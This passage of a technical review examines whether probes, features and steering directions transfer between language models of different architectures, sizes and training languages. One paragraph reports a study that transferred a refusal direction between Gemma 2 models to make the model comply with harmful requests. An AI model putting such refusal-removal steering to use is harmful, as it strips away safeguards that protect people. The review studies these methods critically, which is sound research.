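Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) report an even closer match in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*. They ran Mamba-130M and Pythia-70M on 10 million tokens of English Wikipedia, took one autoencoder from the middle of each model, and recorded only whether each feature was on or off at each token. They scored pairs of features by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens where both features are on divided by the number where at least one is on. For each Mamba feature, they kept the highest score with any Pythia feature. Of the 12,288 Mamba features, 12,285 (99.98%) scored above 0.35, the threshold for what they call strong alignment.

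A score of 0.35 is modest. If two features are on equally often and score 0.35, each is on without the other at almost half of its tokens. For the study's best match, which scored 0.41, the same calculation gives 42%. Single-token features should score close to 1 between two models with the same tokenizer, and Wang and colleagues found many near-perfect matches between the same Mamba model and a slightly larger Pythia, so it is surprising that Nagaraj and colleagues found none.

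Every best score also lay between 0.23 and 0.41, although one would expect features for brackets, place names and legal language to differ much more in how well they match. Overlap by chance is one possible reason for such a narrow range. Two independent features that are each on at a share p of tokens have an expected score of

p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p).

At p = 0.01, unrelated features would score 0.005, so a score of 0.35 would be strong evidence of a match. At p = 0.52, unrelated features would score 0.35 and reach the threshold. A Pythia feature that is on at nearly every token could also reach the threshold without a match, because its score with any Mamba feature would be close to the share of tokens at which that Mamba feature is on. If most Mamba features were on at around 38% of tokens, most would score about 0.38 with it.

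Sparse autoencoders should produce features that are on much less often than this, but Nagaraj and colleagues do not report how often theirs were on. They also did not compute a chance level, for example by shuffling tokens. They based the threshold of 0.35 on the range of scores they observed, and they acknowledge that it describes their data and is not an absolute standard. The study also has no seed baseline, so even a genuine score of 0.38 would not show whether Mamba differs from Pythia more than a second Pythia trained from a different seed would.

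From the remaining three features, Nagaraj and colleagues hypothesize that Mamba's limited state forces it to combine unrelated formatting details. One of these features responds to slashes in web addresses, hyphens in school grades and capital letters in a Spanish phrase, while its closest match in Pythia responds only to line breaks after times in tables. Presenting the idea as a hypothesis seems right for a single pair of features. Mamba's autoencoder had 12,288 features and Pythia's had 32,768, and a smaller autoencoder may combine details because it has fewer features to represent them. The models also differ in size, and this version of Pythia was trained on a deduplicated copy of the Pile, so the training data do not match exactly either.

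### Thirty-five vision models trained on ImageNet

Vision research offers more architectures to compare on the same data. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2026) studied 35 models, all trained on ImageNet-1k, a collection of labelled pictures in 1,000 classes. The models included convolutional networks, which slide small filters across a picture; transformers, which cut the picture into patches and use attention between them; and two hybrid designs, ConvNeXt and Swin. Both the convolutional networks and the transformers included some models trained to predict the labels and others trained with self-supervised objectives, such as filling in hidden parts of a picture.

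Wu and colleagues grouped the models into families by architecture and objective, then measured how well various similarity scores separated the families. Their main measure, d′, is the average similarity within families minus the average between families, divided by the typical spread of the similarities. It was 3.95 for a score that compares the distances between pictures, 2.96 for one that uses a map limited to rotation and reflection, and 2.09 for one that uses an unrestricted linear map.

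The family matters less when the map has more freedom. This could mean that networks with different architectures make the same information linearly available but arrange it differently. If so, probes should survive a change of architecture better than the angles and distances between concepts do. But d′ would also fall if the flexible map were noisier or gave nearly every pair a similar score, and Wu and colleagues leave the explanation open. Even with the unrestricted map, d′ is 2.09, so the families still differ by about two standard deviations.

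When Wu and colleagues combined all their scores and clustered the models, the training objective sometimes mattered more than the architecture. Self-supervised convolutional networks were closer to self-supervised transformers than to supervised convolutional networks. The two hybrid designs clustered with models trained to fill in hidden parts of images.

Researchers who changed architecture and objective together could therefore have mistaken an effect of the objective for an effect of the architecture. Changing the objective also partly changed the data, because all the models saw the same pictures but the self-supervised ones did not learn from the labels. The clean test of architecture compares models with the same objective. Among models trained on labels, the clustering still separated convolutional networks from transformers. It is unknown how much of that separation goes beyond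 what a change of seed would produce, because models within a family differ in more than their seeds.

### Linear maps between architectures

Matching two features shows that they respond to the same inputs, but not that a concept direction from one model works in the other after a linear map. A feature might match well but have no causal effect in the second model, or a direction might transfer well even though the autoencoders divided the concept differently.

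The closest experiment to a direct test is a vision study, *Exploring the Interchangeability of CNN Embedding Spaces* (McNeely-White, Sattelberg and colleagues, 2020). The researchers took ten convolutional networks of different designs, all trained on the same ImageNet pictures. For each ordered pair of networks, A and B, they fitted a linear map from A's last activation to B's, using 1.3 million pictures without their labels. They then fed A's converted activations into B's classifier.

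The classifier is in effect 1,000 probes, one per class, so this procedure transfers B's probes to A by the correct rule. The transferred probes worked almost as well as A's own, with a median accuracy change of −1.9% relative to A's own classifier and a worst case of −11.6%. ResNet-v2's probes are 78.7% accurate on its own activations and reached 82.5% in PNASNet, whose own probes reach 82.9%. When an untrained PNASNet replaced A, accuracy never exceeded 5.5%, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

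This is direct evidence that probes can still work after a change of architecture, but the conditions were easy. All ten designs are convolutional. The concepts are the classes the networks learned to predict, and the pictures used to fit the map include every class. The map also connects final layers, where theory already predicts a linear relation between networks that make equal predictions. McNeely-White and colleagues add that accuracy alone can mislead, because a linear map that preserves A's accuracy can always be computed from the two classifiers' weights, even if the activations are dissimilar. Their fitted maps did not use those weights, so the result isn't trivial. But they had only one copy of each network, so they had no baseline from networks that differ only in random seed.

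For language models, no published study appears to have used a linear map to transfer a labelled concept direction between a transformer and a recurrent model trained on the same text. Kotama and colleagues came closest, fitting linear maps between whole activations of the recurrent RWKV-4-Raven-7B and the transformer Tulu-Pythia-6.9b. Both models were first trained on the Pile, and they share a tokenizer and have 32 layers, with 4,096 numbers in each activation. Averaged over five layers, the maps explained 49% of the variance in new text from RWKV to Pythia and 54% in the other direction. A map fitted only to noise would explain none, so the two architectures have a good deal in common.

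To test whether the shared part was useful, Kotama and colleagues used a linear map to join the first layers of one model to the remaining layers of the other. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) had introduced this technique for vision networks in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*. The joined models answered school science questions, on which guessing scores about 25%. With Pythia's layers first, they scored 56 to 60%, close to the 62% of RWKV alone. With RWKV's layers first, they scored only 35 to 43%, compared with 65% for Pythia alone. The share of variance explained was similar in both directions, so it is a poor guide to how well the second model can use the first model's representations. It also doesn't show whether a concept that accounts for little of the variance transfers perfectly or is lost entirely.

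The maps have no seed baseline either, and Kotama and colleagues list a control with two models of the same family as future work. It is therefore unclear whether the change of architecture explains the low 49% or two Pythia models would score about the same. The data also match only in the first stage of training, because both models later learned to follow instructions from overlapping but different collections.

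Gabriel and colleagues fitted linear maps between five models, including another pair trained on the Pile, Pythia-1.4B and Mamba-1.4B. To test a map, they averaged one model's final activations over a short text, converted the average, and checked whether the closest of 32 candidate averages from the other model came from the same text. Every map, including the two between Pythia and Mamba, succeeded at least 70% of the time, compared with 3% for guessing. Recognising a text is easier than carrying over a concept, because shared vocabulary can be enough to identify the text.

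There is at least evidence that both architectures have concept directions to translate. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) compared Mamba-2.8b with BTLM-3b, a transformer, both trained on the SlimPajama dataset. They trained versions of each model to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" was in the prompt, then looked for the correct answer in the activations. Mean-difference probes fitted to easy questions with truthful answers ranked correct answers to harder questions above incorrect ones 78% of the time in Mamba and 75% in BTLM, even when the model was trained to answer wrongly. Steering also worked in both models, but only moderately, changing the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM.

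Paulo and colleagues computed each direction in the same model where they used it, so their results don't show that the directions correspond between models. They did not fit a linear map between the two models, which would have let them compare one model's truthfulness probe with the other's, as Chen and colleagues did for other probes between transformers.

Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M would be a good pair for a first test because their training text, tokenizer and activation length match. Researchers could fit a map between their activations on neutral text, use it to transfer probes and steering directions for several concepts from Pythia to Mamba, and repeat the test between two seeds of each architecture. However, both models are small and may represent complex concepts poorly.

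## Experiments that change the size of the model

A larger model of the same design performs the same operations with more layers and longer activation vectors. This changes the substrate less than replacing attention with a recurrent state does, but it matters in practice because finding a concept direction takes less compute in a small model. Whether the training data stay fixed depends on the model family.

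### Sizes that learned from the same text

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) built the Pythia suite for comparisons of this kind. Eight models trained on the same roughly 300 billion tokens in the same order, with the same number of tokens in every training step. Another eight trained on a copy of the Pile without near-duplicates. That copy has 207 billion tokens, so these models went through it about one and a half times.

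Even in Pythia, models of different sizes also differ in other ways. A wider network can't start from the same initial weights as a narrower one, so their starting weights differ, as they would if the seed had changed. Biderman and colleagues also lowered the learning rate from 0.001 for the smallest model to 0.00012 for the largest. And a larger model learns more from the same text, so a concept may fail to translate because the smaller model never learned it.

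Some pairs of Pythia models would let researchers separate the effect of width from that of depth. The 410M and 1.4B models both have 24 layers, but their activations have 1,024 and 2,048 dimensions, respectively. The 1B and 1.4B models both have activations with 2,048 dimensions, but they have 16 and 24 layers. Most pairs in the experiments below differ in both width and depth.

Outside Pythia, developers usually train their larger models on more text. In *Gemma 2* (2024), Google DeepMind's Gemma Team reports training the 2B model on 2 trillion tokens, the 9B on 8 trillion and the 27B on 13 trillion. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives totals that rise with model size from 2 trillion to 14 trillion.

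### Letting one model finish another's computation

Chen and colleagues fitted linear maps within three model families, using web text. To test a map, they used it to connect the layers of A, up to a middle or later one, to the remaining layers of B, as Kotama and colleagues did. The joined model then predicted the next token of new text. The table gives the average loss, the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct token, so lower is better. The percentages compare each result with the loss of B alone.

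| | Pythia 70M (A), 160M (B) | GPT-2 small (A), medium (B) | Gemma 2 2B (A), 9B (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 3.60 | 3.07 | 2.52 |
| B alone | 3.14 | 2.77 | 2.36 |
| A into B | 3.99 (+27%) | 3.08 (+11%) | 3.28 (+39%) |
| B into A | 4.21 (+17%) | 3.35 (+9.1%) | 2.73 (+8.3%) |
| B into A's space and back into B | 3.29 (+4.7%) | 2.81 (+1.4%) | 2.66 (+13%) |

Because the loss is a logarithm, these percentages make the damage look smaller than it is. An increase from 3.14 to 3.99 means that the correct token typically gets 2.3 times less probability than it does from Pythia-160M alone. The factor is 2.5 for Gemma and 1.4 for GPT-2.

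But B's later layers can hardly make up for everything that A's earlier layers did not compute, so A's own loss is a fairer standard. The GPT-2 combination nearly matches it (3.08 against 3.07), which fits Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the weaker model limits the combination. In the other two pairs, the combination does worse than either model alone, and its loss is higher than A's by 0.39 for Pythia and 0.76 for Gemma. A's weakness therefore doesn't fully explain the results for those pairs.

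It is unknown how much of this loss comes from size, because Chen and colleagues did not join two Pythia-70M models with different seeds. Joining them might also have lost 0.39.

### The rank limit

A map from a narrow model into a wide one has a built-in limit. For Pythia-70M and 160M, the matrix M turns 512 numbers into 768. Write m₁, m₂, … for its columns, each a vector in the larger model's space, and a₁, a₂, … for the numbers in A's activation. Then

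M h_A = a₁m₁ + a₂m₂ + … + a₅₁₂m₅₁₂.

Each output of the map is a combination of 512 vectors plus a fixed offset, so the outputs vary along at most 512 of B's 768 dimensions, however much data the experimenter uses to fit the map. The same limit applies to probes, because Rᵀw is also a combination of 512 vectors. A map in the opposite direction can reach all of A's space, but it sends at least 256 dimensions of B to zero, so concepts that are distinct in B may merge in A.

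The last row of the table helps to show how much of the loss comes from the limit. Chen and colleagues converted B's activations into A's space and back again, then ran the rest of B on the result. The result lies in the same 512-dimensional region as A's converted activations, yet Pythia-160M predicts almost as well from it, losing 0.15 compared with 0.85 for A's activations. The region can evidently hold nearly all the information B needs, so most of the loss must arise because A's activations are mapped to the wrong points within it. For Gemma the round trip loses 0.30 out of 0.92, so the limit may matter more there, although a map fitted only for the round trip might do better.

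The rank limit affects a single concept less than a large set of features. A randomly chosen direction in 768 dimensions has, on average, two thirds of its squared length inside any given 512-dimensional subspace, so the best copy within that subspace would have a cosine similarity of about 0.82 with the original. A sparse autoencoder has to describe the whole activation, and the limit removes a third of the dimensions it can use. When Chen and colleagues moved an autoencoder from Pythia-70M to 160M, the share of variance it left unexplained rose from 17% to 52%. They think the rank limit partly explains this increase.

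### Probes between Pythia sizes

The Pythia pair also provides the cleanest evidence on probes. Chen and colleagues found that, on eight yes-or-no classification tasks, a probe trained on the 70M model and moved to the 160M model without retraining was about as accurate as a probe trained on the 160M model.

They also tested probes that read only a few autoencoder features. These transferred worse, especially on tasks about code and identifying a text's language, but retraining the probes on the same transferred features fixed the problem. The probes may have transferred poorly because the fitting inputs came from general web text, mostly English prose.

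Transfer also varied by type of feature. Chen and colleagues used another language model to rewrite sentences, keeping their structure but changing their meaning. Features that responded to every version, such as one for the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently between the two GPT-2 models. Features that responded to only some versions, and so presumably to meaning, tended to transfer either very well or hardly at all, a split that an average over all features would not show. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models use their extra dimensions mostly for increasingly specific meanings.

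### Why German transferred and Greek did not

Steering shows the same kind of split. Chen and colleagues took European Parliament texts in English and 20 other languages and subtracted the average English activation from the average activation in each of the others. They mapped the resulting directions from Gemma 2 2B into the 9B model and counted how often the 9B model answered 163 English prompts in the intended language. These are some of the results.

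| Language | The 9B model's own direction | Direction from the 2B model |
|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 55% | 0% |
| French | 9% | 69% |
| Italian | 7% | 56% |

Averaged over all 20 languages, the 9B model's own directions succeed 32% of the time and the imported ones 22%. The imported directions therefore succeed about 70% as often overall, but almost none of the individual languages are close to that ratio.

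The 2B model's own Greek direction works 85% of the time, so both sizes have a usable one, but the map fails to connect them. The failure therefore doesn't look like a missing concept. Chen and colleagues found that transfer worked better for languages that are more common in web text, as one would expect if the inputs used to fit the map contained too little Greek. Refitting the map on text with plenty of Greek would test that explanation. Until then, the result is poor evidence that the concept of Greek depends on model size.

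The French result casts doubt on using the target model's own direction as the standard of comparison, because an imported direction wouldn't normally beat it by 60 points. The 9B model's French direction works 77% of the time after conversion into the 2B model, so the direction itself seems sound. The problem is probably how the 9B model reacts to it at the chosen strength. A translatability ratio for French would be close to 8, which shows only that its denominator is unreliable.

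### Steering a 9B model from a 2B model

Bello and colleagues used the same two Gemma sizes to test their hypothesis that models with the same training data are linearly related. They fitted a map from layer 20 of the 2B model to layer 20 of the 9B, using 10 million tokens. They recommend matching layers by relative depth, but the models have 26 and 42 layers, so layer 20 is 77% of the way through the 2B and 48% of the way through the 9B.

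After showing that imported directions could make the 9B model write about dogs or switch to French, the researchers tested refusal. They computed a direction from 128 harmless and 128 harmful requests and used it to make the model comply with harmful ones. GPT-4.1 rated each answer as harmless or harmful. The imported direction had much the same effect as the model's own, whether it came from the smaller or the larger model, but each average rests on 15 answers, so its standard error can be as large as 13 percentage points. The baseline was the unsteered model; a random direction of the same strength would have shown how much of the change came from the disturbance alone.

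A broader test used 13 sets of two-choice questions on topics such as narcissism and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). For each question, Bello and colleagues measured how strongly the 9B model preferred one answer when steered with its own direction and when steered with the imported one. The average correlation between the two sets of measurements was 0.73 to 0.98, depending on the topic.

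Those correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because the same model answers the same questions both times and tends to answer "yes" to some of them whatever the steering. If neither direction had any effect, the two sets of scores would be identical and the correlation would be 1. The low squared differences that Bello and colleagues report have the same weakness. A better measure would compare the changes from the unsteered scores. Bello and colleagues also kept the map's offset when converting concept directions, which adds the same vector to each one.

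Bello and colleagues also compared the feature vectors of two sparse autoencoders, one per model. They fitted a linear map from the 9B model's 16,384 features to the 2B model's and found an error of about 114 (the square root of the summed squared errors), far below the error for random matrices. If each feature vector has length 1, as is usual, the squared lengths add up to 16,384 and the squared errors to about 13,000, so the map explains about 21%. This kind of map would explain about 22% (3,584/16,384) by chance, because it has 3,584 coefficients for each number it predicts. The random matrices may have had a larger error only because their entries were larger. This comparison therefore gives the hypothesis no clear support.

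Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, ran a steering test with stronger controls on Qwen3, a family of models that reason in writing before they answer. He took a direction that makes the 1.7B model skip double-checking and mapped it into three larger models, the largest with 235 billion weights. On 400 mathematics questions, the mapped direction shortened the larger models' output by 30 to 35%, compared with 30% in the 1.7B model. Random directions sent through the same maps made the output longer. In the 8B and 30B models, directions computed from each model's own activations shortened output slightly less, by about 26%.

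The savings are similar across sizes partly because Vitenko chose each model's steering strength to bring its saving as close as possible to the small model's, within a limit on lost accuracy. The comparison with random directions doesn't have this problem and is good evidence that the direction kept its function. On competition problems, steering lowered accuracy by 3 to 7 percentage points at every size.

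### The history of each pair

Bello and colleagues' hypothesis requires models trained on the same data. Chen and colleagues describe the models in each of their pairs this way, but the developers' documents support that description only for Pythia.

| Models compared | Training text | Shared ancestry |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | Same tokens in the same order | None known |
| GPT-2 small and medium | Presumed the same, but not public | None known |
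| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2 trillion and 8 trillion tokens | Both learned from a larger model's predictions |
| Llama 3.2 1B and 3B with the older 8B | Overlap unknown | Weights cut from the 8B, then training on predictions of the 8B and a 70B |
| Qwen3 1.7B, 8B and 30B | Amounts for each size not compared | All three learned from larger models |

Gemma 2's 9B model trained on four times as many tokens as the 2B. Both learned by distillation, in which a larger teacher model supplies the training targets, while the 27B model trained from scratch. *Gemma 2* mentions distillation "from 27B to 9B" but doesn't name the 2B model's teacher, though it was probably the same one.

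Concepts may translate less well between models trained on different amounts of text, and better between models that share a teacher. The 39% loss in Chen and colleagues' table could therefore overstate the effect of size, and the successful steering could understate it.

The refusal test has another problem because it used versions of the models that Google had fine-tuned as assistants. A larger teacher model generated most of the example answers for the fine-tuning. If the two assistants represent refusal similarly, it may be because they were trained on similar refusals.

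Small Llama models have an even closer link to the large ones. *Llama 3.2* (2024) reports that Meta made the 1B and 3B models by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, which means removing parts of the trained network. Meta then trained them further, using the predictions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as targets. According to NVIDIA's documentation, this further training used up to 9 trillion tokens.

Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, used these models to test steering across sizes. They fitted a linear map between the vectors that the models use to score possible next tokens, then applied it to steering directions. Directions from the 1B and 3B models for behaviours such as flattery and refusal also worked in the 8B model. They lacked information about the training data and assumed a large overlap. The inherited weights are a bigger problem, because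 the 3B model began as a pruned Llama 8B. The result shows that a direction can survive pruning and retraining, but it is weak evidence about whether directions would transfer between independently trained models of different sizes.

The way Qwen3 was trained raises a similar doubt about Vitenko's result. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) credits the smaller models' reasoning ability to distillation from stronger ones. Double-checking is part of how these models reason, so they may have learned both the habit and their way of representing it from the same source.

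### How a shared teacher could produce agreement

In ordinary training, a model learns from each position in a text only which token came next. In distillation, the teacher gives a probability P_T(x) to every possible next token x, and the student adjusts its own probabilities P_S(x) to minimise

−Σ P_T(x) log P_S(x).

The student therefore also learns the probabilities that the teacher gives to all the words that did not appear. Suppose that a teacher's initial weights happen to lead it to represent "quaint" as an insult. It gives "quaint" a high probability after "The film was slow and", and two students of different sizes learn to do the same. A sentiment probe transferred from one student to the other then gives "quaint" the same low score in both. The experimenter concludes that the representation of sentiment doesn't depend on model size, but perhaps neither student would have represented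 the word this way if it had learned from the text alone.

This is unlikely to be limited to single words. Roeder and colleagues proved that models that make equal predictions have linearly related final layers if those layers have equal length, and distillation pushes both students towards the predictions of one teacher.

The effect may not always be large. Minimising the sum above is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence from the teacher. Nielsen and colleagues trained bird classifiers this way, and the classifiers matched their teacher's predictions but lost its attributes. Lee and colleagues found that the angles between token vectors agreed well across sizes in GPT-2 and Llama 3 but much less in Gemma 2, despite Gemma's distillation.

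What a student learns also depends on the kind of teacher output it is trained on. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) trained students on lists of numbers produced by a Qwen2.5-7B teacher with a preference for cats. A student from the same pretraining run as the teacher showed the preference 68% of the time, up from 2%. In students of four other sizes, the change was between −3.7 and +0.7 percentage points. Number lists carry far less information than probabilities for every word of ordinary text, so this result doesn't rule out distillation as a confound in general, but it shows that students don't pick up everything from a common teacher.

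A direct test would hold the model's size and training text fixed and change only whether it learns from a teacher. While developing Gemma 2, the Gemma Team trained two such 2B models on 500 billion tokens each, one from scratch and one distilled from a 7B teacher. The distilled model averaged 67.7 on three benchmarks, and the model trained from scratch averaged 60.3. If concept directions from the distilled model translated better than the other model's into the teacher, or into a second student of another size, researchers could estimate how much of the agreement within released model families comes from the teacher.

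The Pythia runs with different seeds would allow a clean test of size without training any new language models. Researchers could transfer probes into one 160M run from three sources: a second 160M run, a 70M run and a 410M run, using the same fitting inputs each time. The second 160M run gives the seed baseline, and the 410M run avoids the rank limit because its activation vectors have more dimensions than the target's. If the probe from the 70M run did worse than the other two, the cause would be either the rank limit or something the smaller model had failed to learn. Testing that probe on the 70M model itself would help to tell which.

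## Experiments that change the training data and keep the architecture

Wang and colleagues found that replacing a transformer with Mamba lowered the average match between features by about 0.02. Whether that is a small effect depends on how far the match falls when the training text changes and the architecture stays the same. Two studies from August 2026 examine changes in training text. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues) compares models that each learned a different language, and *Double Trouble* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos) adds a second language to the training of an English model.

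### New documents and a new distribution

New documents from the same source differ from the old ones only by chance. Suppose two models each train on a random half of a web collection. If each half has a million sentences and one sentence in 10,000 mentions a certain solvent, each half has about 100 such sentences, and the two counts typically differ by about 14, or 14%. With 100 million sentences per half, the counts are around 10,000 and typically differ by about 140, or 1.4%. Two large enough halves therefore provide nearly the same information about all but the rarest subjects.

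Changing the distribution of the training data can create differences that more data doesn't remove. For example, if solvents are mentioned in one of every 50 sentences in chemistry papers and one of every 100,000 in court judgments, collecting more of both kinds of text doesn't narrow that gap. The words around those mentions also differ.

Switching the language of the training text is an extreme change of distribution because the two corpora have hardly any words in common, but they still describe the same countries, animals and weather.

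### Models that share no language

*Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models* (2019), by Conneau, Wu and colleagues, reports an early experiment of this type. They compared separate BERT models for English, French, German, Russian and Chinese and fitted rotations between them. In one test, they trained extra layers on top of the English model to recognise names or parse sentences. They then ran Chinese text through the Chinese model, rotated its activations into the English model's space and applied the English-trained layers. This worked fairly well, although a single model trained on both languages usually did better.

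As a baseline, Conneau and colleagues also included a second English model trained on the same text with a different seed. Comparing the two English models on identical sentences would have been an easier test than comparing models on translations, so the researchers gave one model paraphrases, which they produced by translating the sentences into French and back.

Zhou and colleagues used the Goldfish models, which Chang, Arnett and colleagues trained separately for 350 languages (*Goldfish*, 2024). The main comparison covers the 36 pairs among nine of these languages (English, Chinese, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi, French, Russian, German and Japanese). All nine models have the GPT-2 architecture with 12 layers, 768-dimensional activations and 125 million weights. Each was trained on the equivalent of 1,000 MB of English text. Russian, for example, takes about 1.8 times as many bytes as English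 to express the same content, so the Russian model was trained on about 1.8 times as many bytes.

English text in the other corpora could have linked the models. Zhou and colleagues sampled 5,000 lines from each corpus and found at most 0.1% English, which comes to about 1 MB per model.

Because no two of these models read the same language, the inputs for every comparison are translations of the same sentences. On one standard collection, the average CKA between the models' last layers was 0.78. It fell to 0.17 when Zhou and colleagues shuffled one side. (Their full list of pairs gives slightly higher averages, about 0.80 and 0.24.)

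They conclude that the gap isolates meaning, but shuffling also removes other similarities between a sentence and its translation. Long English sentences usually have long translations, and names and numbers often stay the same. Length affects a sentence's average activation, particularly in models like these, which add a different vector at each position. Shuffling only among sentences of similar length would show how much of the gap comes from meaning.

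Individual words matched less well than sentences. When Zhou and colleagues compared the activations of words that translate each other, CKA was 0.38, against 0.03 after shuffling. Similarity also varied by language pair, with English and German scoring 0.82 and Chinese and Arabic 0.64. The best predictor of a pair's score was how much the two grammars differ (a correlation of −0.64). That correlation is less certain than it looks because the 36 pairs come from only nine models. Speakers of related languages also tend to write about similar things, which may explain part of the correlation.

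### Why a rotation beat a more flexible map

CKA doesn't provide a map, so Zhou and colleagues fitted several kinds of map. For each pair of languages, they used 80% of about 5,000 translated sentences for fitting. They then converted the activation of each remaining sentence and retrieved the activation in the other language that was closest in direction. A retrieval counts as correct if it finds the sentence's translation.

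| Map | Correct among test sentences | Correct among all sentences | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 0.0% | 2.26 |
| Rotation (Procrustes) | 88.7% | 77.5% | 0.69 |
| Unrestricted linear map with offset | 81.4% | 66.3% | 0.44 |
| Small neural network | 80.9% | 64.3% | 0.46 |

Without a map, retrieval accuracy is close to the 0.1% expected from guessing among about 1,000 sentences. The models evidently use unrelated coordinates, so there is no sign that their weights came from a common source.

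The unrestricted map has a lower error than the rotation but finds fewer translations. Ordinary overfitting doesn't explain this, because the error in the table was measured on sentences that weren't used to fit the map. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the maps minimise a different quantity from the one the test measures. An unrestricted map can reduce squared error by stretching and squeezing the space, but this changes the angles that retrieval depends on, which a rotation preserves.

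Shrinkage may contribute too. When least squares can't predict a coordinate well, it gives a value close to the average. If a map captures 64% of the variance, its outputs spread only 80% as widely as real activations. The converted sentences then end up closer together, and one French sentence near the average can be the closest match for many English ones. There is no direct evidence for either explanation yet.

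The better map therefore depends on the use. A rotation seems better for finding a concept's counterpart or for keeping the relations among several concepts. An unrestricted map could be better for predicting the value of a single probe, but Zhou and colleagues did not test this. If a rotation works, that also suggests the two models have similar geometry.

Even the rotation leaves much of the target activations unexplained. In layer 8, it matches an English sentence to its French translation, out of all the sentences, 98% of the time. But the squared error in that layer is 62 to 86% of the squared length of the target activations when English is paired with French, Russian, Chinese or Arabic. The French activations effectively occupy 67 directions, while the error spreads over about 246, and 73% of the error lies outside the French model's 50 main directions.

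Zhou and colleagues argue that errors in such directions hardly matter because the target model barely uses them. That may be true for retrieval, but a direction with little variance can still represent a concept. Ding and colleagues lowered the accuracy of a sentiment probe by deleting the directions along which BERT's activations varied least.

### Moving a country from one model into another

Similar geometry doesn't guarantee that one model can use another's activations. To test this, Zhou and colleagues replaced activations in one model with rotated activations from another, for example with English as the source and German as the target.

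1. Run the English model on "The capital of France is" and record its activation at "France" in every layer.
2. Rotate each activation with the map for that layer.
3. Run the German model on the German sentence for the capital of Spain. At the word for Spain, replace its activations with the rotated ones, from some starting layer to the last.
4. Check whether the German model now gives "Paris" a higher probability than it did without the replacement.

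Thirty countries give 870 ordered pairs. The rotated activations raised the probability of the source country's capital in 66 to 85% of cases, depending on the target language (French, German, Spanish, Japanese or Chinese).

Three controls help interpret these figures. Zhou and colleagues found the ceiling by inserting the target model's own activation for the other country, which succeeded in 76 to 98% of cases. They measured the effect of disturbance alone by inserting random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the English model's activations, which succeeded in about 50% of cases. English activations without a rotation did worse than 50%, perhaps because they push the target model consistently in a wrong direction. For German, the rotation achieved 85% and the ceiling was 98%, so the rotation kept (85 − 50)/(98 − 50), or about 73%, of the effect above the random control.

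The maps came from weighted averages over whole sentences but worked on single words in a different task, so they probably hadn't just fitted the test. The rotated activation may carry only the identity of the country, with the German model supplying the capital from its own weights. That would still be a successful translation of the concept "France".

However, the criterion for success is lenient. Zhou and colleagues write that the prediction flips to the English model's answer, but a rise in the probability of "Paris" from 1% to 1.1% also counts as a success. They chose each language's starting layer to favour the ceiling and the rotation. With a fixed start at layer 2, the German result was 80% instead of 85%.

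The fixed start also served for six further relations between English and German, with the same maps. The figures are percentages of successful pairs.

| Relation | Pairs | German model's own activation | Rotated English activation | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 870 | 98 | 80 | 49 |
| City to country | 870 | 96 | 75 | 43 |
| Country to continent | 398 | 88 | 53 | 5 |
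| Landmark to city | 450 | 77 | 61 | 39 |
| Work to author | 132 | 55 | 47 | 17 |
| Work to composer | 56 | 75 | 79 | 64 |
| Invention to inventor | 56 | 55 | 70 | 39 |

The random control ranges from 5 to 64%, so chance is not always 50%. For continents, 53% is a large effect. The last two rows exceed their ceiling, which is probably noise, since 56 pairs come from only eight facts. Even the 870 pairs reuse the same 30 countries, so they are much less informative than 870 independent trials.

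The unrestricted map failed this test. It raised the probability of both capitals, and often raised that of the target's own capital more. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to overly large activations and a shift that was the same for every country. They had fitted the map's offset on sentence averages, so the offset may have been wrong for single words. The failure is a reason to avoid such maps when the inputs used to fit them differ from the test inputs, but it is weaker evidence against a linear relation between the models.

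### What else differs between the Goldfish models

Each Goldfish model has its own vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, built from text in its language, so changing the language also changes the tokenizer. This is hard to avoid for languages with different scripts, but if a concept translated badly, the cause could be the tokenizer rather than the content of the text. Chang and colleagues add that the corpora vary in subject and quality, with more news in some languages and more social media or books in others.

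Model size also confounds the finding that similarity grows with the amount of text. Zhou and colleagues compared models trained on 5, 10, 100 and 1,000 MB, and CKA rose with each increase. But the models for 5 and 10 MB have 4 layers, 512-dimensional activations and 39 million weights, while those for 100 and 1,000 MB have 12 layers, 768 dimensions and 125 million weights. The increase from 10 to 100 MB therefore combines ten times as much text with a model about three times as large. The other two increases keep the model size fixed, so the evidence that similarity rises with more text is stronger than the evidence for how much it rises. The number of sequences per training step also rises, from 4 to 64.

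The study also lacks a seed baseline, so it can't show how much of the gap between 0.78 and 1 comes from the change of language. Two English Goldfish models with different seeds might score 0.80 or 0.95. One comparison suggests that the shared training recipe contributes to the agreement. CKA stayed roughly level across layers between Goldfish models of different languages, but it dipped in the middle layers between the English Goldfish model and Pythia-160M, which is also English and has the same depth and width.

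### Adding a second language to English

Mukherjee and colleagues used one tokenizer for all their models and included a seed baseline. They trained 40 transformers, each with 310 million weights, using the same architecture, training recipe and source of English text. Some models learned only English. The others alternated between English and one of eight other languages: Chinese, French, Persian, Dutch, Ukrainian, Bulgarian, Indonesian or German. The text came from BabyBabelLM, which has about 100 million tokens per language from material such as conversations with children, children's books and subtitles.

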